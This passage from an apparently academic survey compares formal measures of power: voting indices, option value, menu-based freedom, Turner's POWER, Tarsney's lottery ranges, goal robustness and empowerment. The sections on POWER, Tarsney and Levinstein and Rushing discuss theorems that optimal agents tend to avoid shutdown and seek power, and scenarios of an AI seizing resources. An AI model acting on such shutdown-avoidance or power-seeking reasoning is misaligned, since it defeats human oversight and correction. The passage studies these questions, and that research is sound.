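Now take a committee whose members A, B and C have 2, 1 and 1 votes, and which needs 3 votes to pass anything. A has half the votes. In the six possible orders, the pivotal member, whose votes bring the total to 3, is as follows:

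- ABC: B
- ACB: C
- BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA: A

A is pivotal in four of the six orders, so its Shapley-Shubik index is 4/6, or 0.67. B and C have 0.17 each.

In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed another method, which ignores order and counts winning coalitions, the groups with enough votes to pass a proposal. Here they are AB, AC and ABC. A member is critical to a coalition that would lose without it. A is critical to all three, B only to AB and C only to AC. A has three of the five critical positions, so its normalized Banzhaf index is 3/5, or 0.60. B and C have 0.20 each.

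Riker tried a third index for an equivalent vote. It credits everyone who is in the coalition when it first becomes large enough to win, instead of only the member who completes it. A gets 6 of the 14 credits, or 0.43, which is less than its share of the votes.

The absolute Banzhaf index is the probability that a member's vote decides the result if every other member votes by coin toss. A decides the result unless B and C both vote no, so its absolute index is 0.75. This is the same calculation as Dahl's measure with the committee as respondent, since a proposal passes with probability 0.75 if A votes yes and 0 if A votes no.

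| Voter | Share of votes | Shapley-Shubik | Normalized Banzhaf | Absolute Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with 2 of 4 votes, when 3 must agree | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| B, with 1 of 4 votes, when 3 must agree | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| One of three equals, majority rule | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| One of three equals, unanimity | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

### Influence or a share of the prize?

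Felsenthal and Machover (2004) argue in *Voting Power Measurement* that the two best-known indices of voting power measure different things. The absolute Banzhaf index measures influence, or "I-power", a voter's ability to affect whether a proposal passes. The Shapley-Shubik index measures "P-power", a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that goes to the winning side. Shapley first worked out how much players in a game could expect to win, and he and Shubik later applied the method to committees.

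If the committee were dividing ten government jobs among the winners, A could expect about 6.7 of them according to the Shapley-Shubik index. But if it were voting on a clean-air law, the winners would have nothing to divide, because everyone would breathe the same air, including the members who voted against the law. The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that most political decisions have consequences the winners cannot divide among themselves.

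Shares of a prize must add up to the whole prize, a property theorists call efficiency, but amounts of influence need not add up to any fixed total. The absolute indices of A, B and C add up to 1.25, while those of three people who must all agree add up to only 0.75. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), which uses the same indices to explain the outputs of AI systems, also notes that the Banzhaf index lacks efficiency. This is a drawback when dividing credit for an output among a system's inputs, but not when measuring how much one voter matters.

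Normalizing the Banzhaf index makes the voters' scores add up to 1, which can mislead researchers. Suppose a committee needs three yes votes and only three of its four members may vote. Each voter is decisive when the other two both vote yes, which has a probability of 0.25. If the fourth member also gets a vote, each of the original three is decisive when exactly two of the other three vote yes, and the probability rises to 0.375. Yet each one's normalized index falls from 0.33 to 0.25. Felsenthal and Machover rejected the normalized index in 1995 because it can fall when a voter takes over someone else's vote, and they concluded that the Shapley-Shubik index was the only reasonable one. Three years later they changed their minds because they realized that such a voter loses only relative influence and gains absolute influence.

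The distinction between influence and prizes explains much of the disagreement, but a formula can have more than one meaning. In 1977 Philip Straffin showed that the Shapley-Shubik index can also measure influence. In his model, all the voters have the same probability *p* of voting yes, with every value of *p* equally likely, instead of tossing separate coins. A is decisive with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², which averages 2/3 over all values of *p*. So A's influence is 0.75 if the others toss coins and 0.67 if they vote as Straffin assumes. Felsenthal and Machover object that Straffin's voters are in effect clones. Coin-tossing is an assumption too, though it is easier to defend for assessing a committee's rules without regard to who its members are. Perrin's second condition was that researchers measure every other term separately, but here they choose one of those terms, how the voters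 behave.

The Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices can give very different results. Suppose one shareholder has 20 per cent of a company's votes and 800 others have 0.1 per cent each. The large shareholder's Shapley-Shubik index is about 0.25. Its Banzhaf index, which treats each shareholder's vote as a coin toss, is close to 1, because the small shareholders' yes votes will almost always come to between 30 and 50 per cent of the total, leaving the large shareholder to decide the result. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites Dennis Leech's finding that, in real bodies with one large member and many small ones, the Shapley-Shubik index tends to understate the largest member's influence.

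Several people invented the influence measure independently. The psychiatrist Lionel Penrose published it in 1946, nearly two decades before Banzhaf, and Douglas Rae, Coleman and Brian Barry later produced versions of it without knowing all the earlier work. Penrose's figure for A would be 0.375, half the absolute Banzhaf index. Rae asked how often voters get the result they want, which for A is about 0.875, or 0.5 + 0.375. These versions measure the same thing, because exact equations convert each into the others. Their agreement follows from algebra, since they all assume independent voters who are equally likely to say yes or no, so they could not have disagreed in the way that Perrin's experiments could have.

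### Agreement about rank

The Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices rank voters in the same order in any weighted vote. Yoshinori Tomiyama proved this in 1987, as Carreras and Freixas (2008) recount in *On ordinal equivalence of power measures given by regular semivalues*. In *Ordinal equivalence of power indices*, Freixas (2011) extends the result to many systems that do not use weights, and concludes that the choice between the two indices hardly matters for ranking people by influence.

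The agreement between the two indices is evidence of convergent validity, but it is less impressive because both rankings largely follow the number of votes each voter has. A voter with more votes can replace one with fewer in any winning coalition, so neither index ever ranks the voter with more votes lower.

Other indices even rank voters differently. Manfred Holler's index counts only minimal winning coalitions, those that would lose if any member left. If five people have 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 votes and need 5 to win, the person with 2 votes belongs to two such coalitions and each person with 1 vote belongs to three, so Holler's index ranks the people with 1 vote above the person with 2. Banzhaf's method reverses that ranking, because the person with 2 votes is critical to five winning coalitions and each person with 1 vote is critical to only three.

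The two main indices also disagree across different voting rules. When the committee gave its fourth member a vote, the original members' absolute Banzhaf index rose, but their Shapley-Shubik index fell from 0.33 to 0.25. No formula could convert one index into the other, because B in the weighted committee and a member of the unanimous committee have the same absolute Banzhaf index, 0.25, but Shapley-Shubik indices of 0.17 and 0.33 respectively.

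Napel is impatient with debates about which index is best. He borrows an analogy from the game theorist Robert Aumann, who compared such tools to road maps and geological maps, which show different features of the same place. The analogy suits the voting indices because researchers calculate them all from the same list of winning coalitions. It fits Dahl's example of the professor and Jones less well, because that example and a committee have no such list in common.

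### Wittman's case for equivalence

Twelve years after Riker's article, Wittman argued in *Various Concepts of Power Equivalence Among Ostensibly Unrelated Approaches* (1976) that seemingly unrelated definitions of power can be equivalent. This is true in some cases, including one that involves the method Dahl used for senators.

Suppose a bill passes with probability 0.9 if senators A and B both favour it, 0.7 if only A does, 0.4 if only B does and 0.1 if neither does. A's support adds 0.5 to the chance of passing when B is in favour and 0.6 when B is opposed. B's support adds only 0.2 and 0.3 respectively in the corresponding cases, so A is more powerful by Dahl's method. March measures power by how far each senator can narrow the possibilities. A's support leaves the probability between 0.7 and 0.9, while B's leaves it between 0.4 and 0.9, so A is again more powerful. Both comparisons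 depend on whether a bill is more likely to pass with A's support alone than with B's alone. Wittman acknowledges that Dahl and March had already noticed this link between their definitions, and that it holds only if nobody has negative influence.

Definitions based on benefit and harm can also coincide. Let A and B divide £10 by each choosing one of two moves at the same time:

| What A receives | B moves left | B moves right |
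|---|---|---|
| A moves up | £6 | £4 |
| A moves down | £5 | £1 |

A can be sure of at least £4 by moving up, and the same move prevents B from getting more than £6. Because the total is fixed, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so A's ability to secure money and A's ability to keep it from B are the same ability. Game theorists call such games zero-sum, since subtracting a constant from the payoffs makes them add up to zero.

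Outside zero-sum games the two abilities can differ. A neighbour who could burn down a farmer's barn has great power to harm the farmer but may have nothing to gain by it. Political theorists disagree about how often power is zero-sum, and *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (Read 2011) reviews the dispute. Whether political power can be exchanged like money is a separate question, but payments can also break the equivalence. Wittman notes that when players can pay one another, even in a zero-sum game, comparing their ability to harm may rank them differently from Dahl's kind of comparison.

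Another difficulty, which Wittman points out, is that Dahl either leaves out costs or assumes that they are the same for everyone. *M* could be the same for someone who can change a council's decision with a phone call and someone who would have to sell a house to do it. Wittman's argument shows that some rankings must agree under stated conditions, but he accepts that different approaches will produce different numbers, so it does not supply the conversions that Perrin's third condition requires. Two animals fighting over a carcass come close to meeting Wittman's conditions if the costs of fighting are low, but a firm and its customers do not, because a sale usually leaves both sides better off.

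Balzer (1992), in *Game theory and power theory*, rejects even a limited merger and calls the two approaches incommensurable. Game theory takes the players' options and payoffs as given, which Balzer thinks suits mainly people who are independent and roughly equal. He contrasts such people with a man who discovers something shameful in a politician's past and threatens to tell the newspapers unless he gets a city job. "Incommensurable" seems too strong, since a theorist could add the threat to the list of moves and calculate as before. But the theorist would first have to know about the threat, and a list of the politician's official powers would not include it.

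## How is power defined as the value of keeping options open?

An index of voting power measures whether a member can change a result, whatever result the member wants. Some economists and AI researchers measure power-to in a similar way, by how well an agent could do at many different goals. Their definitions have much the same mathematical form as option value, the gain from being able to choose later, after learning more.

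### Waiting to find out

Suppose a project costs 100 and will be worth either 150 or 50, with equal odds. A firm that commits now will gain 50 or lose 50, so on average it gains 0. A firm that can wait until it knows the value will invest only if the project is worth 150. It gains 50 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 25, so being able to wait is worth 25.

The difference comes from the order of two steps. Let *V* be the project's eventual value, E an average over what might happen, and max the larger of two numbers:

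choosing now: max(E[*V* − 100], 0) = 0

choosing later: E[max(*V* − 100, 0)] = 25

The first firm picks the action that is best on average, and the second averages over the best action in each case.

Waiting would gain the firm nothing if it learned nothing in the meantime. Waiting would also gain nothing if the firm could cancel the project and get its 100 back, because it could then commit now and cancel in the bad case. The option to wait is worth more when the project's possible values are further apart. If the project might be worth 180 or 20, waiting gains 40, although the average value is still 100.

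The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions like this in 1974. Arrow and Fisher considered building on natural areas, which people may later regret. In 1994 Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in their book *Investment under Uncertainty*, which explains why firms put off projects that look profitable on average. In the example, the firm is uncertain about the world but not about its goal, which is to make money.

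### Not knowing what one will want

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between menus, meaning sets of items from which a person will later pick one. Kreps assumed that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. He also assumed that if some items add nothing to a menu, they still add nothing when the menu gets longer. Anyone whose choices fit these assumptions behaves as if they were unsure of their own future tastes and valued each menu by the formula

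value of a menu = Σ (probability of a taste) × (utility, under that taste, of the best item on the menu)

where Σ means adding up over all the tastes the person might turn out to have.

For example, a traveller might be choosing a hotel with a pool, a library or both. The traveller is equally likely to arrive energetic, when a swim would be worth 10 and a book 4, or tired, when a swim would be worth 2 and a book 8. A hotel with only a pool is worth (10 + 2)/2 = 6, and one with only a library is worth (4 + 8)/2 = 6. A hotel with both is worth (10 + 8)/2 = 9, although the traveller will use only one of them.

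Someone who watched these choices could not work out the probabilities. Every hotel would have the same value if the traveller had a 0.2 chance of arriving energetic, with a swim worth 25 and a book worth 10, and a 0.8 chance of arriving tired, with a swim worth 1.25 and a book worth 5. Sadowski (2009) points out in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* that models of this kind could not distinguish a person's tastes from their beliefs. Einstein had the same difficulty when his measurements on sugar fixed only the product of Avogadro's number and the radius of a molecule. Sadowski gets round the problem by letting people's choices of menu depend on information they receive.

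Some people prefer smaller menus. A person on a diet, for example, may prefer a restaurant that has no desserts. Kreps's first assumption excludes such people, but *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) allows for them. Its model also uniquely determines the set of possible tastes, which Kreps's could not.

### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, ranked menus without using tastes at all. They proposed three axioms:

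- All menus with a single item offer the same freedom.
- Two items offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new item to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Each axiom sounds reasonable, but the only ranking that satisfies all three is by number of items. Tea alone and coffee alone are equal by the first axiom, and by the third they remain equal if we add juice to both. Repeating this step shows that all pairs are equal, then all menus of three, and so on. By the second axiom, tea and coffee together offer more than tea alone. By the third, this remains true if we add juice to both, so three drinks offer more than two.

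Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this counting principle "naive". It implies that if a traveller can already take a blue car, adding a red car increases their freedom as much as adding a train would. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) partly avoids the problem by counting two outcomes as one if the agent would be indifferent between them under every preference it might have.

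They also prove that counting options can agree with averaging over tastes. Suppose there are six possible outcomes and an agent is equally likely to have any order of preference among them. If its menu contains *m* of the outcomes, the best of these has an average rank of 7/(*m* + 1), where rank 1 is the agent's favourite. The average is 3.5 for one option, 2.33 for two and 1.75 for three. The longer the menu, the better its best item is on average, so the two methods rank menus in the same order. But the agreement is a matter of algebra, as it was for the versions of Penrose's voting index, and it depends on every order of preference being equally likely. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, treats counting as the case in which the researcher uses no preferences. If the researcher has one order of preference to go by, the value of a menu is the value of its best item.

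Basteck and Lojkine's method also covers voting. A member whose vote decides the result has two outcomes on the menu, yes and no, while any other member has one. The expected size of the menu is therefore 1 plus the probability of being decisive. The committee member with two of the four votes had an absolute Banzhaf index of 0.75, so that member's expected menu size is 1.75.

The same count can measure power-over. Suppose three people take turns choosing one object each from *a*, *b* and *c*, and the second and third people both like *a* best and *c* least. The first person can take any of the objects, so they have three options for their own outcome. They have only two options for the second person's outcome, because the second person will take *a* if it is still available and *b* if it is not.

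### POWER

Turner and colleagues define POWER for an agent in a Markov decision process, the model of states, actions and rewards that AI researchers often use. To calculate the POWER of a state *s*:

1. Choose a probability distribution *D* over reward functions, and draw a reward function *R* from it.
2. Find *V*\*, the highest total of discounted reward that any policy could collect under *R*, starting from *s*.
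3. Subtract *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s* now, because the agent has no control over that.
4. Multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, where γ is the discount rate. An agent that received a reward of 1 at every later step would collect γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ), so this step turns a total into an average reward per step.
5. Average the result over all the reward functions in *D*.

As a formula,

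POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Now suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state for ever and receives that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can choose between *k* lasting end states will go to the one with the highest reward. The chance that all *k* rewards are below some number *x* is *x*^*k*, so the highest of them averages

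∫₀¹ (1 − *x*^*k*) d*x* = 1 − 1/(*k* + 1) = *k*/(*k* + 1)

As γ approaches 1, rewards on the way to an end state stop mattering, and POWER approaches *k*/(*k* + 1) for *k* end states, which is 1/2 for one, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. The second end state adds 1/6 and the third only 1/12.

POWER depends on how often an agent can occupy the states it can reach, as well as on how many there are. Suppose an agent in state A can stay there or step to state B, but B always sends it straight back. Its POWER in A is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as γ rises from 0 towards 1, because the agent can spend only half its time in B even when B is the better state.

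These numbers do not form a ratio scale. An agent that has been shut down controls nothing, yet its POWER is 1/2 instead of 0. If every reward were higher by 1, the values for one, two and three end states would become 1.50, 1.67 and 1.75, although the agent could do the same things as before. So we can't use POWER to call one state twice as powerful as another.

POWER has the same form as Kreps's formula. Both average the value of the best available option over possible goals. In POWER, the menu consists of the ways an agent could divide its time among the states. But Kreps's probabilities and utilities have to fit a person's choices, whereas researchers who use POWER choose the distribution over goals themselves. Kreps's traveller also benefits from having both a pool and a library because the traveller doesn't yet know which to want. The agent in Turner and colleagues' model knows its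 reward function, so if the highest reward is in one end state, it gains nothing from being able to reach the others. Those other states have value in the formula because the researcher is uncertain which reward function the agent has.

### How much depends on the distribution of goals

Changing the distribution can reverse the ranking of states by POWER. Suppose the reward for being shut down is equally likely to be any value from 0.8 to 1, while the other rewards still range from 0 to 1. The shutdown state now has a POWER of 0.9. A state that can't lead to shutdown would have to lead to at least ten other end states to have more. Turner and colleagues accept this dependence and note that the shutdown state has the most POWER if the distribution rewards only shutdown.

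They deal with it by asking what holds for most distributions of reward functions. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room with two lasting end states, left and right. Take any reward function that gives the three end states different rewards, such as 1, 0.5 and 0. Of the six ways to assign these rewards, two give shutdown the highest reward and four give it to a state in the room, so entering the room is optimal for most assignments. The general theorems cover whole distributions as well as single reward functions, and apply if one set of options contains a copy of the other with the states swapped. In the video game *Pac-Man*, one move may lead to immediate death and a single "game over" screen, while the other moves leave thousands of outcomes open. An agent that maximizes its average reward will therefore avoid the fatal move under most reward functions, though few of these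 resemble the game's actual score.

This use of "most" gives every reassignment of rewards the same weight, but people who build AI systems do not choose reward functions that way. Thorstad objects that the theorems are "designer-neutral", so they do not show what is likely given the choices designers will actually make. Thorstad adds that the results directly concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and that a further argument is needed to show that agents would pursue power over people. The first objection is fair if the theorems are meant as a forecast. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage an agent to seek power.

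The original theorems also assume that agents act optimally. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends them to many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing a procedure's settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. The proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. This answers the worry about optimality, but Thorstad's point about designers still applies, because the proportion of possible settings that lead to power-seeking is not the probability that someone will use one of them.

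### When the route to more POWER is a detour

Even with a fixed distribution, the action that leads to more POWER can be suboptimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues give a case in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions and the second for 2/3.

In a simple example, an agent can walk to a room or to a fork in a corridor. At the fork, it must turn left or right and stay on that side forever. In the room, it can stay forever or go on to the fork. The agent can therefore reach three lasting states from the room (the room itself, left and right) but only two from the fork. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, POWER is 3/4 in the room and 2/3 at the fork.

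In a third of cases, the room has the highest reward of the three, so the agent should go there. In the other two thirds, the agent should end up on the left or the right. It could get there through the room, but it would waste a step in a place with a lower reward, so it should go straight to the fork. The room keeps more options open, but most agents have no use for the extra one. POWER depends on how good the best option is on average, not on how often a particular action is best.

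### Agents that cannot find the best policy

The definition of POWER implies that anyone sitting at a piano can play a sonata, because some sequence of key presses would produce one. This comes close to Morriss's vehicle fallacy. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery. Any player has a policy available that picks the winning number, but nobody would call that an ability to win.

A proposed variant therefore replaces the best possible policy with the one the agent would actually follow for each goal. Suppose an agent can enter either of two rooms. The left room has an enormous number of buttons. Half lead to one end state and half to another, so the agent soon learns how to reach both. The right room has just as many buttons, but one leads to a third end state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. The agent will almost certainly never find the buttons that lead to the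 third and fourth.

| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| POWER, assuming the best policy | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| POWER, using what the agent knows | 2/3 | 1/2 |

These figures again assume independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1. An agent that knows everything would have more power in the right room, but a realistic agent has more in the left room. Power measured by this variant also rises as the agent learns, even if nothing else changes. To use the variant, a researcher has to know what policy the agent would follow for every goal in the distribution, including goals it has never had.

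### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney considers many distributions of goals instead of choosing one. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and an agent's power in a situation consists of the lotteries it could bring about there. The agent picks the available lottery with the highest expected utility. Its goals are "randomly generated", which means that the process that produced them favours no outcome over another, rules out no pattern of preferences, and gives complete indifference zero probability. Tarsney counts a form of power as a convergent instrumental goal only if it predicts the choices of agents with such goals under every distribution that meets these conditions.

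Tarsney considers four ways in which situation X might give an agent more power than situation Y:

| Form of power | What X must offer | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery that Y offers, and others | Is more likely to choose X than Y |
| Interiority | A range that extends beyond Y's lotteries in every direction | Chooses X with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, after swapping some outcomes in Y's lotteries | Is at least as likely to choose X as Y |
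| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, after swapping some outcomes in Y's lotteries | Is more likely to choose X than Y |

As an example of inclusion, suppose Y offers only cake while X offers cake or fruit. An agent that prefers fruit will choose X, and one that prefers cake will be indifferent. If both preferences are equally likely and indifferent agents toss a coin, a random agent chooses X with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

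Interiority is stronger. Suppose there are three outcomes. In Y the agent can give any one of them a probability of 0.5, leaving 0.25 for each of the others. In X it can give any one of them 0.8, leaving 0.1 for each of the others. X is better whatever the agent wants. For example, an agent with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 has an expected utility of 0.625 in Y and 0.85 in X. It would accept a risk of up to about 26 per cent of getting the worst outcome if it would otherwise move from Y to X. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power may increase an agent's power in roughly this way. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) uses a similar relation for menus of lotteries, where one menu dominates another if everyone who is not indifferent between all lotteries would strictly prefer it.

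Free information can also expand the range of lotteries but never shrink it, because an agent can ignore what it learns and act as before. For example, the firm that learns what its project is worth can still invest in either case.

Real choices usually open some options and close others, so inclusion and interiority rarely apply. The permuted versions cover more cases because they ignore which outcomes an agent can bring about. A choice between tea and coffee then gives more power than juice alone. But permuted inclusion doesn't guarantee that agents are more likely to choose the wider range. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping A and B turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower two,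 so going down gives more power. Yet agents that prefer A to B go up and those that prefer B to A go down, and the two preferences are equally likely.

Tarsney's approach also gives a different answer in the case of the room and the fork. The agents in this model care only about final outcomes, so they lose nothing by walking through the room. The room offers every outcome that the fork does and one more. A third of random agents strictly prefer the room, and if the rest toss a coin, two thirds of all agents go there. The figure was only one third in Turner and colleagues' model because that model also counts rewards along the way.

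### Why some situations cannot be ranked

None of Tarsney's four relations ranks every pair of situations. Tarsney uses a choice between two situations, each with ten possible outcomes, to prove that no other convergent form of power could either. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves each of the others with a probability of 1/9. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, which leaves each of the others with 1/12.

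An "easy to please" agent gives nine of the outcomes a utility of 1 and the other a utility of 0. In the first situation it rules out the outcome with a utility of 0, so it expects a utility of 1. In the second it expects 11/12. A "hard to please" agent gives a utility of 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the other nine. It expects 1/9 in the first situation and 1/4 in the second, so it prefers the second.

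Someone who doesn't know which outcomes an agent likes also doesn't know whether it is easy or hard to please. A random agent will probably choose the first situation if nearly all agents are easy to please, and the second if nearly all are hard to please. Both populations can meet Tarsney's conditions, so any ranking of the two situations would predict the wrong choice for one population.

POWER can assign each state a number only once the researcher has chosen a distribution of goals. If the ten utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average expected utility is 0.545 in the first situation and 0.568 in the second, so the second gives slightly more power. Among easy-to-please agents, the averages are 1 and 0.917, so the first gives more. POWER fails Perrin's second condition, that every other term be measured separately, because nobody has measured the distribution of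 goals for future AI agents.

### Near-absolute power

Tarsney's result matters less when one of the options is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can also produce any lottery by choosing at random, so it has every lottery available in any other situation. No agent that maximizes expected utility could do better elsewhere, whether it is easy or hard to please. Real agents can't be certain of anything, but near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small differences to expected utility.

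In the example with ten outcomes, suppose a third situation lets the agent give any outcome a probability of 0.99, with the rest spread evenly over the others. A hard-to-please agent now expects a utility of 0.99 instead of 0.25, which would justify a large risk. An easy-to-please agent expects 0.999, but would still slightly prefer to rule out the one terrible outcome and be sure of a utility of 1. Tarsney makes the same exception for agents whose prospects are already very good, and another for cases in which seeking power is very costly.

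How much the theory predicts about AI therefore depends on the opportunities AI agents will have. If some agents have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, most goals would give them a reason to take it. If agents have many rivals and even the strongest has no realistic chance of such power, Tarsney thinks the convergence results may reveal relatively little about what they will do.

A person can have absolute power in this sense without having power over anyone who objects. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when people want different toppings and will not give way, because one person can then be sure of getting mushrooms only if nobody else can prevent it.

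### Robustness to surprises

A measure of power can also hold the agent's goal fixed and vary the agent's circumstances. Two people are taking a bus to the airport that has a 20 per cent chance of breaking down, and only one of them has enough money for a taxi if it does. That person is certain to arrive, while the other has an 80 per cent chance. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, call this advantage "goal robust power". A chess player who controls the centre of the board has it too, because the position will help against many replies. This is close to the original idea of option value, in which the firm knows what it wants and is uncertain only about the world.

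Levinstein and Rushing distinguish it from "goal agnostic power", the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, for which they cite Turner and colleagues. They note that goal agnostic power depends on what an observer believes about the agent's goals. Suppose one position guarantees outcome A but makes B and C impossible. In another, the agent has a 0.6 chance of success if it tries for A and a 0.9 chance if it tries for B or C. Averaged over the three goals, the chance of success is 0.33 in the first position and 0.8 in the second, so the second gives more goal agnostic power, even though an agent that wants A is better off in the first.

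Their third kind of power is control over resources that matter to people, including influence over what other people do. They think this is the kind people mainly worry about with AI, and a person can have more of it without having more of the other two. The President of the United States has more of it than anyone else, but the office would hinder someone who wanted to play professional baseball or avoid the press. Most people would accept an easy 10 million dollars, but many would actively avoid becoming president.

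Levinstein and Rushing argue that any AI system with a distant goal will probably seek robustness, because plans can fail, but that what it will seek in practice is much harder to predict. An AI that wants to calculate digits of π might try to seize every chip factory. It might instead decide that its calculations would be safer in a thriving economy that kept producing and improving chips, or in hardy microbes engineered to calculate π and scattered across the galaxy. They conclude that people should be uncertain whether advanced AI would seek control of the resources humans need, and they personally estimate a 25 per cent chance that it would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

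Robustness is more useful to the agent than POWER is, because it concerns the goal the agent actually has. But it is harder to use in predictions about unknown agents, because measuring it requires first finding out what the agent wants. Instrumental convergence was appealing because it seemed to make this unnecessary.

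## What does empowerment measure, and does it rank situations as other measures do?

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later perceives. It can be calculated without specifying what the agent wants, or even the distribution of possible goals that POWER requires. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) as a "universal" measure of control. They suggested that one measure might cover three cases: sugar lets a bacterium live longer and reach more places, high status gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. Their experiments, however, used simulated agents on a grid.

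### Information and control

The unit of empowerment is the bit. Learning how a fair coin landed gives a person 1 bit of information. Learning which of eight equally likely things happened gives 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions would be enough to find out. In general, the uncertainty about an outcome *S*, called its entropy, is

H(*S*) = −Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*)

where *p*(*s*) is the probability of the outcome *s*. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess.

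Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(*A*; *S*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *A*)

Here H(*S* | *A*) is the average uncertainty about *S* that remains for someone who knows *A*. Let *A* be the button a guest presses in a hotel lift and *S* the floor where the lift stops. If the guest is equally likely to press any of eight buttons and the lift always goes to the chosen floor, H(*S*) is 3 bits and H(*S* | *A*) is 0, so the mutual information is 3 bits. If the guest always presses 5, the mutual information is 0, because the floor is certain even without knowing *A*.

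A guest who always presses 5 still has as much control over the lift as anyone else. Empowerment therefore uses channel capacity, which is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could produce:

𝔈 = max I(*A*; *S*), over all probability distributions of *A*

Both guests have 3 bits of empowerment, so the measure avoids Morriss's exercise fallacy. *A* can also be a sequence of *n* actions, in which case *S* is the agent's sensor reading after the last action.

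In their introduction to the subject, also called *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain that the actions must cause the readings. People carry umbrellas when rain is likely, so umbrellas give information about rain, but carrying one doesn't cause rain. Researchers therefore have to work out what would happen if someone set the action from outside.

When every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach. Eight states give 3 bits and sixteen give 4. In such a world, empowerment ranks situations in the same order as Pattanaik and Xu's rule of counting options.

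Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose the lift goes to the right floor 90 per cent of the time and otherwise stops at one of the other seven at random. Knowing which button the guest pressed still leaves 0.47 + 0.1 × log₂ 7 = 0.75 bits of uncertainty about the floor, so the guest's empowerment falls from 3 bits to 2.25. If the lift ignored the buttons and stopped at random, the guest's empowerment would be 0.

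*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) also treats other agents' actions as a source of noise, which interferes between an agent's actions and its own future. In its simulation, two agents joined by a tendon each tried to maximize their own empowerment. A stronger agent came to dominate a weaker one, while agents of similar strength cooperated. Empowerment is a form of power-to, and in this simulation pursuing it led to power-over only when the agents were unequal.

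### Sensors and horizons

Empowerment combines an agent's control with its ability to perceive that control. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, a neurosurgeon sees that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any effect of the firing, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. By the same reasoning, an official whose signature closes a factory abroad gains no empowerment from it if the official never learns of the closure.

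Salge and colleagues describe a simulation that varies the two abilities separately. An agent moves around a grid with a box in the middle. If it can push the box and see where the box is, its empowerment is highest near the box, because different routes to the same square leave the box in different places. If it can push the box but not see it, its empowerment is the same everywhere. If the box is fixed, empowerment is lower nearby because the box is in the way, whether or not the agent can see it.

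The researcher also has to choose the horizon, the number of steps *n*. Suppose an agent on a grid can stay still or move one square in any of four directions. With a horizon of one step, it can reach five squares (2.32 bits) from the middle of either an open field or a locked three-by-three room. With a horizon of five steps, it can reach 61 squares (5.93 bits) in the field but only 9 (3.17 bits) in the room.

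Empowerment can stop ranking situations if the horizon is too long. In a maze of 100 squares, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable squares), and it tended to be higher in squares with a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze. With 100 steps, the agent could get from any square to any other, so every square would have the same empowerment, log₂ 100 bits. In what Salge and colleagues call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", an agent that can do everything has no reason to prefer one place to another.

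### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

In simple cases the two measures rank situations the same way. If an agent can go straight to any of *k* lasting end states, its empowerment is log₂ *k*. Its POWER is *k*/(*k* + 1) when rewards are independent and uniform and γ is close to 1. Both rise with *k*, and each determines the other. With eight end states, for example, POWER is 8/9 and empowerment is 3 bits.

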